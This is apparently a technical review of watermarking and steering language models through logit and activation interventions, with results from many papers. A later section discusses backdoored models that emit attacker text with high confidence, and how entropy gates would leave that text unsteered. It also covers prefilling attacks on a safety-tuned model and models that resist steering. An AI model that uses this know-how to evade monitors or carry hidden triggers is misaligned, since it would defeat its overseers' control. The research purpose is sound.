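| Next-token distribution | Spike entropy | Lower bound on green share | Exact green share | Tokens until z averages 4 |
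|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over very many tokens | 1.00 | 88% | 88% | 28 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.93 | 82% | 86% | 31 |
| Favourite at 90% | 0.63 | 56% | 64% | 215 |
| Favourite at 99% | 0.57 | 51% | 52% | about 13,000 |

With ten equally likely tokens, about five are usually green, and adding to their logits moves most of the probability to them. When one token already has a 99% probability, whether the model writes a green token depends almost entirely on that token's colour. If it is green, the model would have written it anyway. If it is red, the addition lowers its probability only to 96%, an effect so small that a detector would need a text as long as a short book to pick it up.

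Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked the theory on about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At the average spike entropy of 0.807, the theory predicts an average of at least 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5, compared with about 100 expected without a watermark. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, including all those outside the lowest quarter by spike entropy. The texts it missed tended to contain memorised passages or fixed formats such as lists of dates and times. In one case, the model reproduced a footballer's quotation almost word for word with the watermark on.

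These results support the view when the addition to the logits is modest, but the detector caught more of the low-entropy texts when the addition was larger. With half the vocabulary green (γ = ½), it missed 23% of texts at δ = 1, 1.6% at δ = 2 and 0.4% at δ = 5. In the strongest setting, with δ = 10 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, it missed none. An addition of 10 would cut the probability of a red token from 99% to about 1% if half of the remaining probability were on green tokens.

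### Why code is hard to watermark

Computer code offers fewer free choices than prose, and one wrong token can break a program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a function should return a sum. "Sum" had the highest logit but was on the red list, so the model wrote "mean", which was green, and the program broke. Human solutions in such tests also average only 57 tokens, so a weak signal has few tokens over which to accumulate.

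A developer therefore has to choose between an addition too weak to detect and one strong enough to damage the code. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, Lee and colleagues' model solved 26.3% without a watermark and 8.6% with an addition strong enough for reliable detection. The addition did override confident choices, but the program needed many of them to work.

The paper's method, SWEET, adds to the logits only where entropy exceeds a threshold, and its detector counts only those positions. On the same problems, it kept the success rate at 18.8% with similar detection. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model solved 33.4% without a watermark, 25.3% with the ordinary watermark, and 32.6% with SWEET.

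The detector can also use entropy without any change to how the model generates text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, 2024) weight each token by its spike entropy, so that a token the watermark could hardly have changed gets little weight. They calculated how often each detector would miss a 200-token text with an average spike entropy of 0.608. A detector that counts all tokens equally would miss 84.1% of such texts. One that uses SWEET's threshold, which discards all but 24 of the 200 tokens, would miss 41.7%, and one that weights tokens would miss 33.4%.

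More recent schemes adapt to text that mixes code and prose. A threshold tuned for prose lets the watermark damage code, while one tuned for code leaves too few marked positions in prose for reliable detection. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups positions with similar next-token distributions and sets each group's threshold from the entropies seen so far. In its tests, a 14-billion-parameter coding model had to write programs and comment on them. On HumanEval, the model solved 82.3% of the problems, and detection scored 97.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding the same amount at every position gave 74.4% and 73.4.

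*SSG* (2026) changes how the program divides the vocabulary, balancing the logits between the two lists. This helps most when the model has a few good options. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. A random split gives both the same colour half the time, and the addition then has no effect on the choice. With δ = 2, the model writes a green token 69% of the time under a random split, but 88% of the time if the split always separates the two. If one token instead has a probability of 99%, always separating it from its only rival raises the green share only from 52% to 53%.

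Some developers look for other parts of the program where the model has more choice. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting comments greatly weakens SWEET and entropy-weighted detection, which suggests that much of the watermark was in the comments. It proposes marking parts of the code that can tolerate changes. *PromptMark* (2026) instructs the model, without changing its logits, to choose variable and function names that carry the mark, and gives it repeated feedback. Its best setting scored 0.994 out of 1 for detection, though names chosen under strict rules often looked unnatural.

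A token can have high entropy and still determine whether a sentence is true. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) measured the entropy of tokens that state facts and found many above 0.695, the threshold above which SWEET applies its watermark. The watermark can therefore change these tokens and introduce factual errors.

Other watermarks have to leave the model's distribution unchanged when averaged over all secret keys. Such a watermark cannot systematically override a confident choice, because that would change the distribution. For one of them, SynthID, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, derive the expected share of green tokens in a single layer:

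¾ − ¼ Σ p²

This is 50% when the model is certain and approaches 75% when probability is spread over many tokens. SynthID applies many watermarking layers to each token, and each layer tends to concentrate the distribution, leaving less entropy for the next. Chen and colleagues weakened every layer by mixing back in 20% of the distribution that layer started from. In 150-token texts from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Zur and colleagues used, detection rose from 75.1% to 79.7% at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

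*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies watermarking schemes whose output no efficient test can distinguish from unmarked text. It proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that such a watermark can survive random replacement of almost half the tokens even if only a fixed fraction of tokens have one bit of entropy, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Earlier schemes with comparable robustness needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew. A token with no entropy still cannot carry a mark, because the scheme must preserve the model's output distribution. This limit does not apply to steering that can change the distribution.

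### Whether commitment adds resistance

In the green-list scheme, the program adds δ to the logits of green tokens after the network has computed them, so the network cannot counteract the addition within that step. The addition shifts the log-odds of any green token against any red one by exactly δ, yet it has almost no visible effect when the model is confident. The effect of steering can therefore fade even when the network does nothing to counteract it.

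The same reasoning applies to Zur and colleagues' result. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of the desired answer by the same amount d at every position. If the answer has probability p without steering, its probability rises by

p(1 − p)(eᵈ − 1) / (1 − p + p·eᵈ)

When an answer's unsteered probability p is small, adding d to its logit raises its probability by roughly p(eᵈ − 1), which is proportional to p. Plotted against p on logarithmic scales, this increase is a straight line with a slope of 1. A constant shift would therefore produce a strong correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of a rare answer, even if the model's commitment to another answer adds no resistance.

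It also predicts that the effect of steering drops suddenly at a fork. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 40% to 1% at token 114, and d is 2 throughout. Steering would add 43 percentage points before the fork and 6 after it, and about half of the sets of ten steered continuations after the fork would contain no correct answer. If the probability fell to 0.1%, 93% of the sets would contain none. The correlation is only 0.57, but measurements this coarse would weaken it under either explanation.

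It is plausible to assume that steering shifts the logits by a constant amount over a moderate range. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive that activation steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before renormalising, which is equivalent to adding to the token's logit. In the Bayesian model by Bigelow and colleagues, steering similarly adds to the log-odds of a behaviour.

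Evidence of added resistance would have to come from how much steering changes the log-odds of the desired answer at each position. This change is the same before and after commitment if the shift is constant, but smaller afterwards if there is added resistance. The comparison is clearest between positions where the answer has the same unsteered probability. If steering raised an answer from 1% to 7% before commitment but only from 1% to 2% after it, the shift in log-odds would have fallen from about 2 to 0.7, and the rarity of the answer could not explain the difference.

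This takes more precise data than ten continuations can provide. The unsteered probability must be measured just as precisely, since mistaking 0.1% for 1% changes the log-odds by 2.3, more than the whole shift in this example. Reading the logits directly can avoid this problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of the desired and undesired answers. It applies steering at several strengths, fits a line to the average difference, and measures steerability by the slope. The model's initial preference affects the height of the line but not its slope.

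An experimenter could measure this slope before and after a fork by cutting the reasoning off at each point and asking for an answer, as Scalena and colleagues did. A lower slope after the fork would be evidence of resistance. The experimenter would need to steer the same number of tokens in both cases, because steering that starts later otherwise acts on fewer tokens, and would need vectors that suit each position. The results would apply only to answers given on demand, since a model left to continue might still correct itself.

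Some models counteract steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task. It made these explicit recoveries at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models made them less often. Some returns to the topic would happen by chance, but disabling 26 internal features that McKenzie and colleagues linked to the behaviour reduced repeated attempts by 25%, and tests with random features supported a link specific to those 26. This is better evidence of resistance than a fall in steering success at a fork. However, it concerns departures from an assigned task and does not establish that resistance grows once the model has settled on an answer.

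*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined models that choose whether to call a tool, such as a search function. A classifier could predict the choice from the activations with over 90% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. Steering against the choice usually made the reasoning longer, and the reasoning contained either arguments against the new direction or justifications for it. Longer reasoning is compatible with resistance, but the log-odds are needed to measure how much of the shift the model cancelled.

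Other results suggest that steering can change an answer that is already largely determined. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On most tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from the activations before reasoning began. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Adding the classifier's direction to the activations still often reversed correct answers, more often than adding random directions of the same size did. In one case, the steered model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

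Cox and colleagues did not measure how often resampling each question gave the same answer, so the model may not have settled on the answers that were predictable. A reasoning model they tested separately seldom changed its answer. They also steered every generated token, including the answer itself, so some answers may have reversed only at the end. In some of these cases, the reasoning was correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. But Zur and colleagues also steered through to the final token, and they had almost no success after the fork. They added their vector at a single strength, whereas Cox and colleagues kept increasing theirs, in most cases until the model no longer gave a readable answer.

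## The view that the decisions that matter are the uncertain ones

On this view, a minority of tokens determine whether a response is safe and helpful, and the model is usually uncertain when it picks them. The tokens in between mostly follow from those earlier choices. Steering at the uncertain steps is therefore enough, and it does not have to override choices the model is confident about. Steering the confident steps too uses extra computation and can make the text worse.

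### Where base models and aligned models disagree

Fei and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with *Nudging*. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned versions trained further to follow instructions. An aligned model wrote answers to a set of questions, and at every token they checked where the base model ranked the aligned model's first choice. They called a position alignment-related if the base model ranked that token below third.

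Base models were much less confident at such positions. Where the base model's top probability was below 0.1, it disagreed with the aligned model over 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the alignment-related positions and flagged about 11% of all tokens. A flagged token was therefore more than 30 times as likely to be alignment-related as an unflagged one. Fei and colleagues attribute the low confidence to the base model's lack of training on alignment data, which leaves it unsure which tokens an aligned response should contain.

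Almost any two versions of a model would show part of this pattern, because a slight change in the logits can replace the top token only where the gap between the top two logits is small. So disagreement at uncertain steps is weak evidence that those steps matter. Intervening at those steps and checking whether the whole response improves would give better evidence.

In *Nudging*, a small aligned model supplies the next word whenever the base model's top probability falls below a threshold, and the base model then continues. Like a mask, this overrides the base model's choice outright, but only at a few steps. Across 11 benchmarks, the base model Llama-2-70b averaged 33.8% on its own and 57.9% with words from an aligned model a tenth of its size. The aligned version of Llama-2-70b averaged 56.7%. The inserted words made up about 10% of the text in most cases.

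Most of the inserted words were formatting or transition words such as "Great", "Here" and "1.". When asked how many slices of apple three siblings ate, the base model immediately answered "3". With nudging, it worked through the siblings one by one and reached the correct total of 6. It could evidently do the sum already, so the inserted words only had to make it write out the steps. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions well.

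Later tests were less favourable. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested the method with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks, and many pairs of guiding and base models did worse than the base model alone. Results tended to be worst when the guiding model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. But capping its share at 15% lowered performance further on difficult pairs, so frequent intervention seems to be a symptom of the problem rather than the cause. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide is often unreliable at the same points as the base model. A bad word from the guide then leads to text where the base model is uncertain again, which triggers another intervention. Finding the uncertain steps helps little unless the guide gives a good signal about what to write there.

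### Adding a value score at uncertain steps

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply the same idea to decoding-time guidance. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, adds to the logits only when the entropy H of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold τ. The probability of each token is then proportional to

p(token) × exp(β × V(text so far + token)) if H > τ

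p(token) if H ≤ τ

V is the output of a value model, a second network that takes a prompt and a partial response and predicts how good the finished response will be. The steering strength β is 1 in the main experiments. To save time, the value model scores only the language model's ten most probable tokens, and the next token is sampled from those ten. Steering can therefore promote the fifth-ranked token over a top token with high probability, but it can't promote any token ranked below tenth.

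The value model has to learn from ratings of whole responses, because nobody has rated the individual tokens. Hu and colleagues used about 117,000 responses scored by a separate reward model. Training the value model to predict the final score at every token made it give nearly the same rating to every token after the opening, so they required only that the average of a response's token ratings match its score. The ratings can then vary, but no single rating has to equal the expected reward from that point on.

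To check that the variation was meaningful, they damaged responses in known places, for instance by inserting "Banana elephant purple." or a sentence of filler. The value model rated the damaged tokens more than one standard deviation below the rest in 84% to 93% of cases. When trained with the obvious method, it detected the damage much less often and reacted mainly to damage in the first few words.

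They then compared several gates, or rules for choosing which steps to steer. The gates used entropy, the ratio of entropy to that of the previous step, the first tokens of the response, steps at which attention reached unusually far back, or steps picked at random. They tested the gates on two small models with two sets of prompts, harmful requests (HEx-PHI) and ordinary ones (AlpacaEval). Plain entropy gave the best results at nearly every share of steered tokens. Random steering did worse throughout, so the gain did not come merely from steering less.

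Steering the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the program steered few tokens, but it fell behind on ordinary ones. The positions that the entropy gate selected help explain this, because they clustered near the start of responses to harmful requests and were spread more evenly through the others. The opening words of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal, while the choices that make an answer to an ordinary question useful occur throughout the answer.

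The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks. A model that gives one token a 78% probability and splits the rest evenly among nine others has an entropy of about 1.0 nats, so the gate opens at many steps where one token is much more likely than the others. Each of the nine has a logit about 3.5 below that of the most likely token, and a value advantage of that size would make it equally likely. Average rewards in these experiments range from about −23 to 18, so value differences of 3.5 between tokens are plausible.

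### Results with 20% to 80% of tokens

For nearly all the models, rewards peaked when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. At the upper end of that range, most tokens were steered, but steering 20% was enough to match best-of-N sampling with eight responses, at about a quarter of the computation. Base Qwen3 models with 20% to 40% of tokens steered matched or beat the developer's instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Base Llama models did so only on safety, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the Llama models' repetitive and less fluent writing.

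The table gives average rewards from a reward model that played no part in training or steering.

| Base model | Requests | Unsteered | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | harmful | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | harmful | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | harmful | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ordinary | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
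| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

On ordinary requests, both Qwen models did better when steering skipped the confident tokens. On harmful requests, all three models did slightly better when every token was steered. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the order on harmful requests changed only for Qwen3-1.7B, and the differences were again small. Leaving confident tokens alone therefore barely reduced these models' safety, as we would expect if the view is right. The further claim that steering confident tokens does damage is supported here for helpfulness but not for safety.

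The best threshold was the same for safety as for other goals, but it selected a larger share of tokens on harmful requests because those requests raised the models' entropy. One of Hu and colleagues' examples suggests why. Asked for help stealing a company's data, the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B warned that this was a serious crime and then listed steps for doing it, while Qwen3-4B refused. Neither base model had gone through the developer's safety training. Steering towards refusal is easiest in a model like the smaller one, since refusing is already one of its likely responses.

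Moderate steering lowered the models' average entropy towards that of the instruction-tuned versions. Entropy rose again once steering passed a certain strength or changed more than a certain share of tokens. Hu and colleagues attribute this rise to the additions overwriting tokens the model had been confident about. The model then has to continue from text it would rarely have written, and it becomes less certain about what comes next.

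If that explanation is right, adding to the logits can override tokens the model is confident about, and the reason to leave those tokens alone would be that changing them brings no benefit. However, the explanation rests on averages. A direct test would count how often steering displaced the model's top token at low-entropy steps.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* extends the argument to a model that already has safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experimenters used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. At each high-entropy step, their program inserts a token chosen with the help of a reward model, generates several versions of the next stretch of text, and keeps the best. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without steering, 26.2%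 with it, and 34.3% when the program instead picked the best of 64 complete responses. Steering at later uncertain steps could therefore still change the outcome after a harmful opening.

The experimenters also varied the entropy threshold on 100 harmful prompts. At 2.0 nats, the program inserted a token at 6.3% of positions and 38% of attacks succeeded. At 1.5 nats, it inserted a token at 9.7% of positions and 26% succeeded. Lowering the threshold further to 0.5 nats raised the share of positions to 16.2% but reduced the attack success rate only to 25%. The remaining attacks may have depended on steps where the model was even more confident, or the reward model may have proposed poor tokens; the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

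In a parallel case from reasoning, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. The models disagreed markedly on about 8% of tokens. The largest disagreements came early, most often about 5% of the way through the response. Words that plan the next move made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of those with the greatest disagreement. Much of the difference in performance was recovered when the larger model wrote one token at each such point and then handed control back to the smaller one.

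These tokens also overlapped strongly with the ones at which the base model had high entropy. Some of this overlap is due to how Shen and colleagues measured disagreement. They mainly used cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence between the two models plus the base model's entropy, so a token can score highly because the base model is uncertain, even if the two models have similar distributions. The success of the one-token takeovers is more reliable evidence that few tokens matter, but their program found those tokens by consulting the better model, not by looking for uncertainty.

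### Models trained to misbehave

Most of this evidence comes from steering base models or ordinary instruction-tuned models towards good behaviour. Fei and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the base model never having been trained on the tokens in question. By the same reasoning, a model trained to misbehave should be confident about the tokens that begin its misbehaviour, because it has been trained on them.

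Ordinary training already reduces uncertainty. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the average entropy per token of one 7-billion-parameter model at 1.175 nats as a base model, 1.055 after it had learned to imitate example answers, and 0.776 after further training to prefer some answers to others. The average doesn't show which tokens the model became more certain about, but a fixed entropy threshold will tend to flag fewer steps as uncertain as training proceeds.

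Training can also change tokens the base model was confident about. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. SimpleRL training left the next-token distribution almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and its changes fell mostly where the base model had been uncertain. DAPO, which puts looser limits on each update and has no penalty for moving away from the base model, left more than 83% of positions almost unchanged, but it changed some tokens the base model had been confident about. Training on example answers changed many more tokens than either method. Where a trained model departs from its base model therefore depends on how the developer trained it.

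The same experiments do support the idea that a few tokens decide the result, even in a trained model. Inserting a small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text brought its performance down to the base level. But the experimenters forced those tokens in, at positions they had found by comparing the two models. Someone steering a model with an unknown fault usually has no copy without the fault to compare it with, and the model's own entropy may not show which positions matter.

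Backdoors are the clearest case in which the decisions that matter would not be the uncertain ones. A backdoored model is trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then write text the attacker has chosen, such as a command that downloads malicious software. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models write the attacker's text with unusually high and unbroken confidence. Its detector flags a response when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, and in most settings it caught nearly all the triggered responses with few false alarms. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy at a step where one token has a probability of 99% cannot exceed 0.18 nats. An entropy gate set at 1.0 nats, or even at 0.5, would therefore block steering throughout that stretch.

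This is an extreme case, because the model has memorised a fixed string. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with typical settings, the attacker's text would appear 3,000 times in training, compared with three times for an ordinary example. A general disposition to deceive or sabotage would have no single wording, and might leave the model uncertain about many tokens in each response. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that when models are instructed to state falsehoods, some become more uncertain about their tokens and others less.

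Steering the uncertain tokens would not be enough in any case, because a model can be unsure of its wording but sure of the outcome. Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 10 and a harmful answer −10, and a model is choosing between two equally likely openings. If it refuses 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% after the second, the openings have values of 8 and −8. With β = 1, steering shifts the gap between their logits by 16 and makes the first opening almost certain. A second model, disposed to give the harmful answer, might refuse only 2% of the time after the first opening and 1% after the second, giving values of −9.6 and −9.8. The shift is now 0.2 logits, which raises the probability of the first opening from 50% to 55% and the overall chance of a refusal from 1.5% to 1.55%. Both models have the same entropy at this step, so a gate based on entropy would treat them alike.

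That calculation assumes a value model that predicts what this language model will do next. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed collection of responses, so it might rate an apology highly regardless of what the steered model tends to write afterwards. Steering would then make the apology likely but not the refusal, much as the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B warned about the crime and then explained it. The gate would open again at later uncertain steps, and the program could keep pushing towards a refusal, but each push could succeed only if some of the ten most probable tokens led to one.

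## The view that a strong enough push overrides settled behaviour

If each unit of steering strength shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount, a model's confidence only determines how strong the steering has to be to change its behaviour. The main support for this view comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who found that a short formula predicts how steering and examples in the prompt together change a model's answers.

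### The belief model

Bigelow and colleagues treat each answer as a choice between a target concept, such as a persona, and everything that does not fit it. The log-odds of the target are

a·m + b + g·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, and a is the shift in log-odds per unit of strength. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples in the prompt, each a question with the answer that fits the target, and g scales their effect. The constant α sets how quickly that effect diminishes, so that each further example has less effect than the one before. With α = ½, for instance, 16 examples have twice the effect of 4.

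The sum is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, which adds the weight of the evidence (here, the examples) to the prior, the belief held before seeing any evidence. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior.

The steering term rests on an assumption about how a model represents a concept. Suppose the log-odds of the concept are d·h plus a constant, where h is the hidden state and d is the concept's direction. Adding m·d to the hidden state gives

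d·(h + m·d) = d·h + m·|d|²

The log-odds therefore rise by m times the squared length of d, whatever h was. A difference-of-means vector only estimates d, so Bigelow and colleagues fit the value of a to the data.

Plotted as a probability, the straight line becomes an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat while the target is unlikely, steep around 50%, and nearly flat again once the target is likely. The behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero, which happens when the number of examples reaches

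N\* = (−(a·m + b) / g)^(1/(1−α))

For a persona that starts at 1%, b is −4.6, so reaching even odds without examples takes a strength of 4.6/a, or 2.3 if a is 2. The table uses this value with g = 1 and α = ½, all invented for illustration.

| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14% | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 0 | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
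| 1 | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 36% | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |

Steering at a strength of 1 shifts the persona's log-odds by 2, both with no examples and with 16. With no examples, that shift looks weak because it raises the persona's probability only from 1% to 7%. With 16 examples, it raises the probability from 36% to 80%.

Bringing the persona to even odds is only half of a full reversal. Making it 99% likely, as its absence was at the start, takes another 4.6 in log-odds and so doubles the required strength. Sinii and colleagues found a related difference when they trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. With greedy decoding, which only requires the right token to be the most likely one, many vectors that each acted at a single layer matched a set of vectors acting at every layer. With sampling, no single-layer vector did, and they suggest that one vector could not lower the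 model's entropy enough. Some pairs of vectors at well-separated layers did almost as well as the full set.

### The persona experiments

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that it rarely adopts by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" One statement was about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would not have raised the overall score.

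Bigelow and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the logits. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength in both directions, and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples and questions for each combination. They then fitted the formula's four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each persona. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for models from the Qwen and Gemma families and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1.

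The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the behaviour to switch. For the main model, the predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.97. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

The formula contains no term that makes steering less effective when the model is more confident. The same value of a had to fit both prompts with no examples, where the model rarely gave the persona's answer, and prompts with 128 examples, where it nearly always did. If steering lost much of its effect at high confidence, the formula's predictions should have been worse.

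A smaller loss could have gone unnoticed, because the correlation compares probabilities, and near 0% and 100% even a large error in log-odds barely changes the probability. The correlation therefore supports the formula well in the middle of the range but only weakly at the extremes, where the model is most confident.

Averaging over questions also hides how confident the model was about each one. Suppose the persona's answer has an average probability of 10%. A shift of 2 in log-odds raises that average to 45% if the answer has 10% on every question, but only to 11% if it has 99% on one question in ten and 0.11% on the rest. The fitted value of a therefore describes the questions as a group, and a single question may respond differently.

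The model answered in one token, with no reasoning beforehand, so its confidence in the token was also its confidence in the outcome. It could not become committed to an answer partway through a text. The experiments therefore support the idea that steering can shift a strong initial preference, but they do not test whether steering still works after a fork like the one Zur and colleagues studied.

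The linear relationship also holds only for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond those ranges, the answers drifted towards chance. If a is 2, a strength of 3 shifts the log-odds by 6, which can bring a persona to even odds only if its starting probability is above 0.25%. How much confidence steering can override therefore depends on a multiplied by the largest strength at which the formula holds.

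### Why some wanted tokens rise and then fall

With only two possible answers, whatever one loses the other gains. In open-ended text, a steering vector changes the logits of thousands of tokens by different amounts. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the steered probability of a token is proportional to

p(token) × exp(α × M(token))

where α is now the steering strength. The margin M is the logarithm of the token's probability in contexts that express the concept, minus the same logarithm in contexts that do not, each averaged over the contexts used to build the vector. A word that is ten times as probable in joyful contexts as in the others has a margin of ln 10, or about 2.3.

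Increasing the strength changes a token's probability at the rate

p(token) × (M(token) − average M)

with the average taken over the current steered distribution. A token gains while its margin is above this average. But the average rises with the strength, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest margin. Most of the wanted tokens therefore reach a peak and then decline.

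In the following invented example, the text so far is "The news made her feel", and the vector steers towards joy.

| Strength | "tired" (margin 0) | "pleased" (margin 1) | "ecstatic" (margin 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 6 | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

The probability of "pleased", the milder of the two joyful words, peaks at 33% at a strength of 4.6, where all three words are equally likely. At higher strengths, "ecstatic" is more likely, and "pleased" is never the single most probable word. The combined probability of the two joyful words follows the S-shaped curve throughout, so steering does override the model's 99% preference for "tired", but it replaces "tired" with "ecstatic" rather than "pleased".

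The theory assumes that each concept has its own set of words and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested its predictions on eleven real models with twelve concepts. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves of concept presence against strength were S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

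At a very high steering strength, the most probable tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". Those for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are words about lying rather than lies. A strong push can evidently displace a model's preferred tokens and still produce words about a behaviour instead of the behaviour.

Sampling can also hide a real effect. In the example, a strength of 2 makes "ecstatic" about fifty times as likely, but there is still about an 85% chance that it won't appear in 32 sampled words. An experimenter who counted completions would probably conclude that the vector had no effect on that word.

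The theory also puts a price on strength. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, steering raises it by

½ × α² × (variance of M)

so twice the strength does about four times the damage. An answer at 0.01% is twice as far from even odds as one at 1%, and if the approximation still held at the strengths involved, overriding it with the same vector would cost four times as much.

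### What predicts whether a vector works

If a is close to zero, a high multiplier will do little except disturb the model. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and had no clear effect on one model they tried, phi-4-mini-instruct. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a way to identify which layers and concepts respond to steering without having to try each one.

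The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. Billa gives a model prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and records the share of prompts for which the correct word has the highest logit at each layer. This share is the layer's linear accessibility, and measuring it requires no training.

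To test the measure, Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible types of answer. Billa added a difference-of-means vector for one answer while the model processed prompts that called for a different one, then measured how much the probability of the steered answer rose. Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise. Questions about continents had an accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the steered answer by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For questions about odd and even numbers, accessibility was mostly below 0.05 and the typical rise was less than one percentage point.

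A 77-point rise is good evidence that steering can override a preference. A constant shift in log-odds raises a probability the most when the starting and ending values are equally far from 50%, on opposite sides, and even then a 77-point rise requires a shift of 4.1. A shift of that size would raise an answer's probability from 1% to 37%. Steering also made two small models get basic facts wrong. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris", and Gemma-2-2B placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris. Billa does not report how probable "London" was before steering, but it was probably much more likely than "Paris".

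Both reversals depended on the layer. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on either model, because the answer could not yet be read with the logit lens there. A trained classifier was a poor guide to the right layer. It could tell the answers apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers did nothing, because the information there was not in a direction that the output step would turn into the right word.

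Billa distinguishes this case from one where the model does not represent the answer at all and no steering method can succeed. When the answer is present but not aligned with the output, a method that finds its direction another way might still work. On geography questions, for example, a small trained network recovered every correct answer from Gemma-2-2B's activations, while the logit lens recovered at most 28%.

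Part of the correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility, which also show almost no effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but remains between 0.84 and 0.93 on three others. The measure also failed on questions about gender, where steering raised the probability of "she" by only 1.2 points from about 40%. This is a shift of just 0.05 in log-odds, and a given shift in log-odds has nearly its greatest effect on probability at 40%. The vector was therefore weak for some reason other than the one Billa gives, which is that the high initial probability left little room for improvement.

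### Steering against malicious instructions

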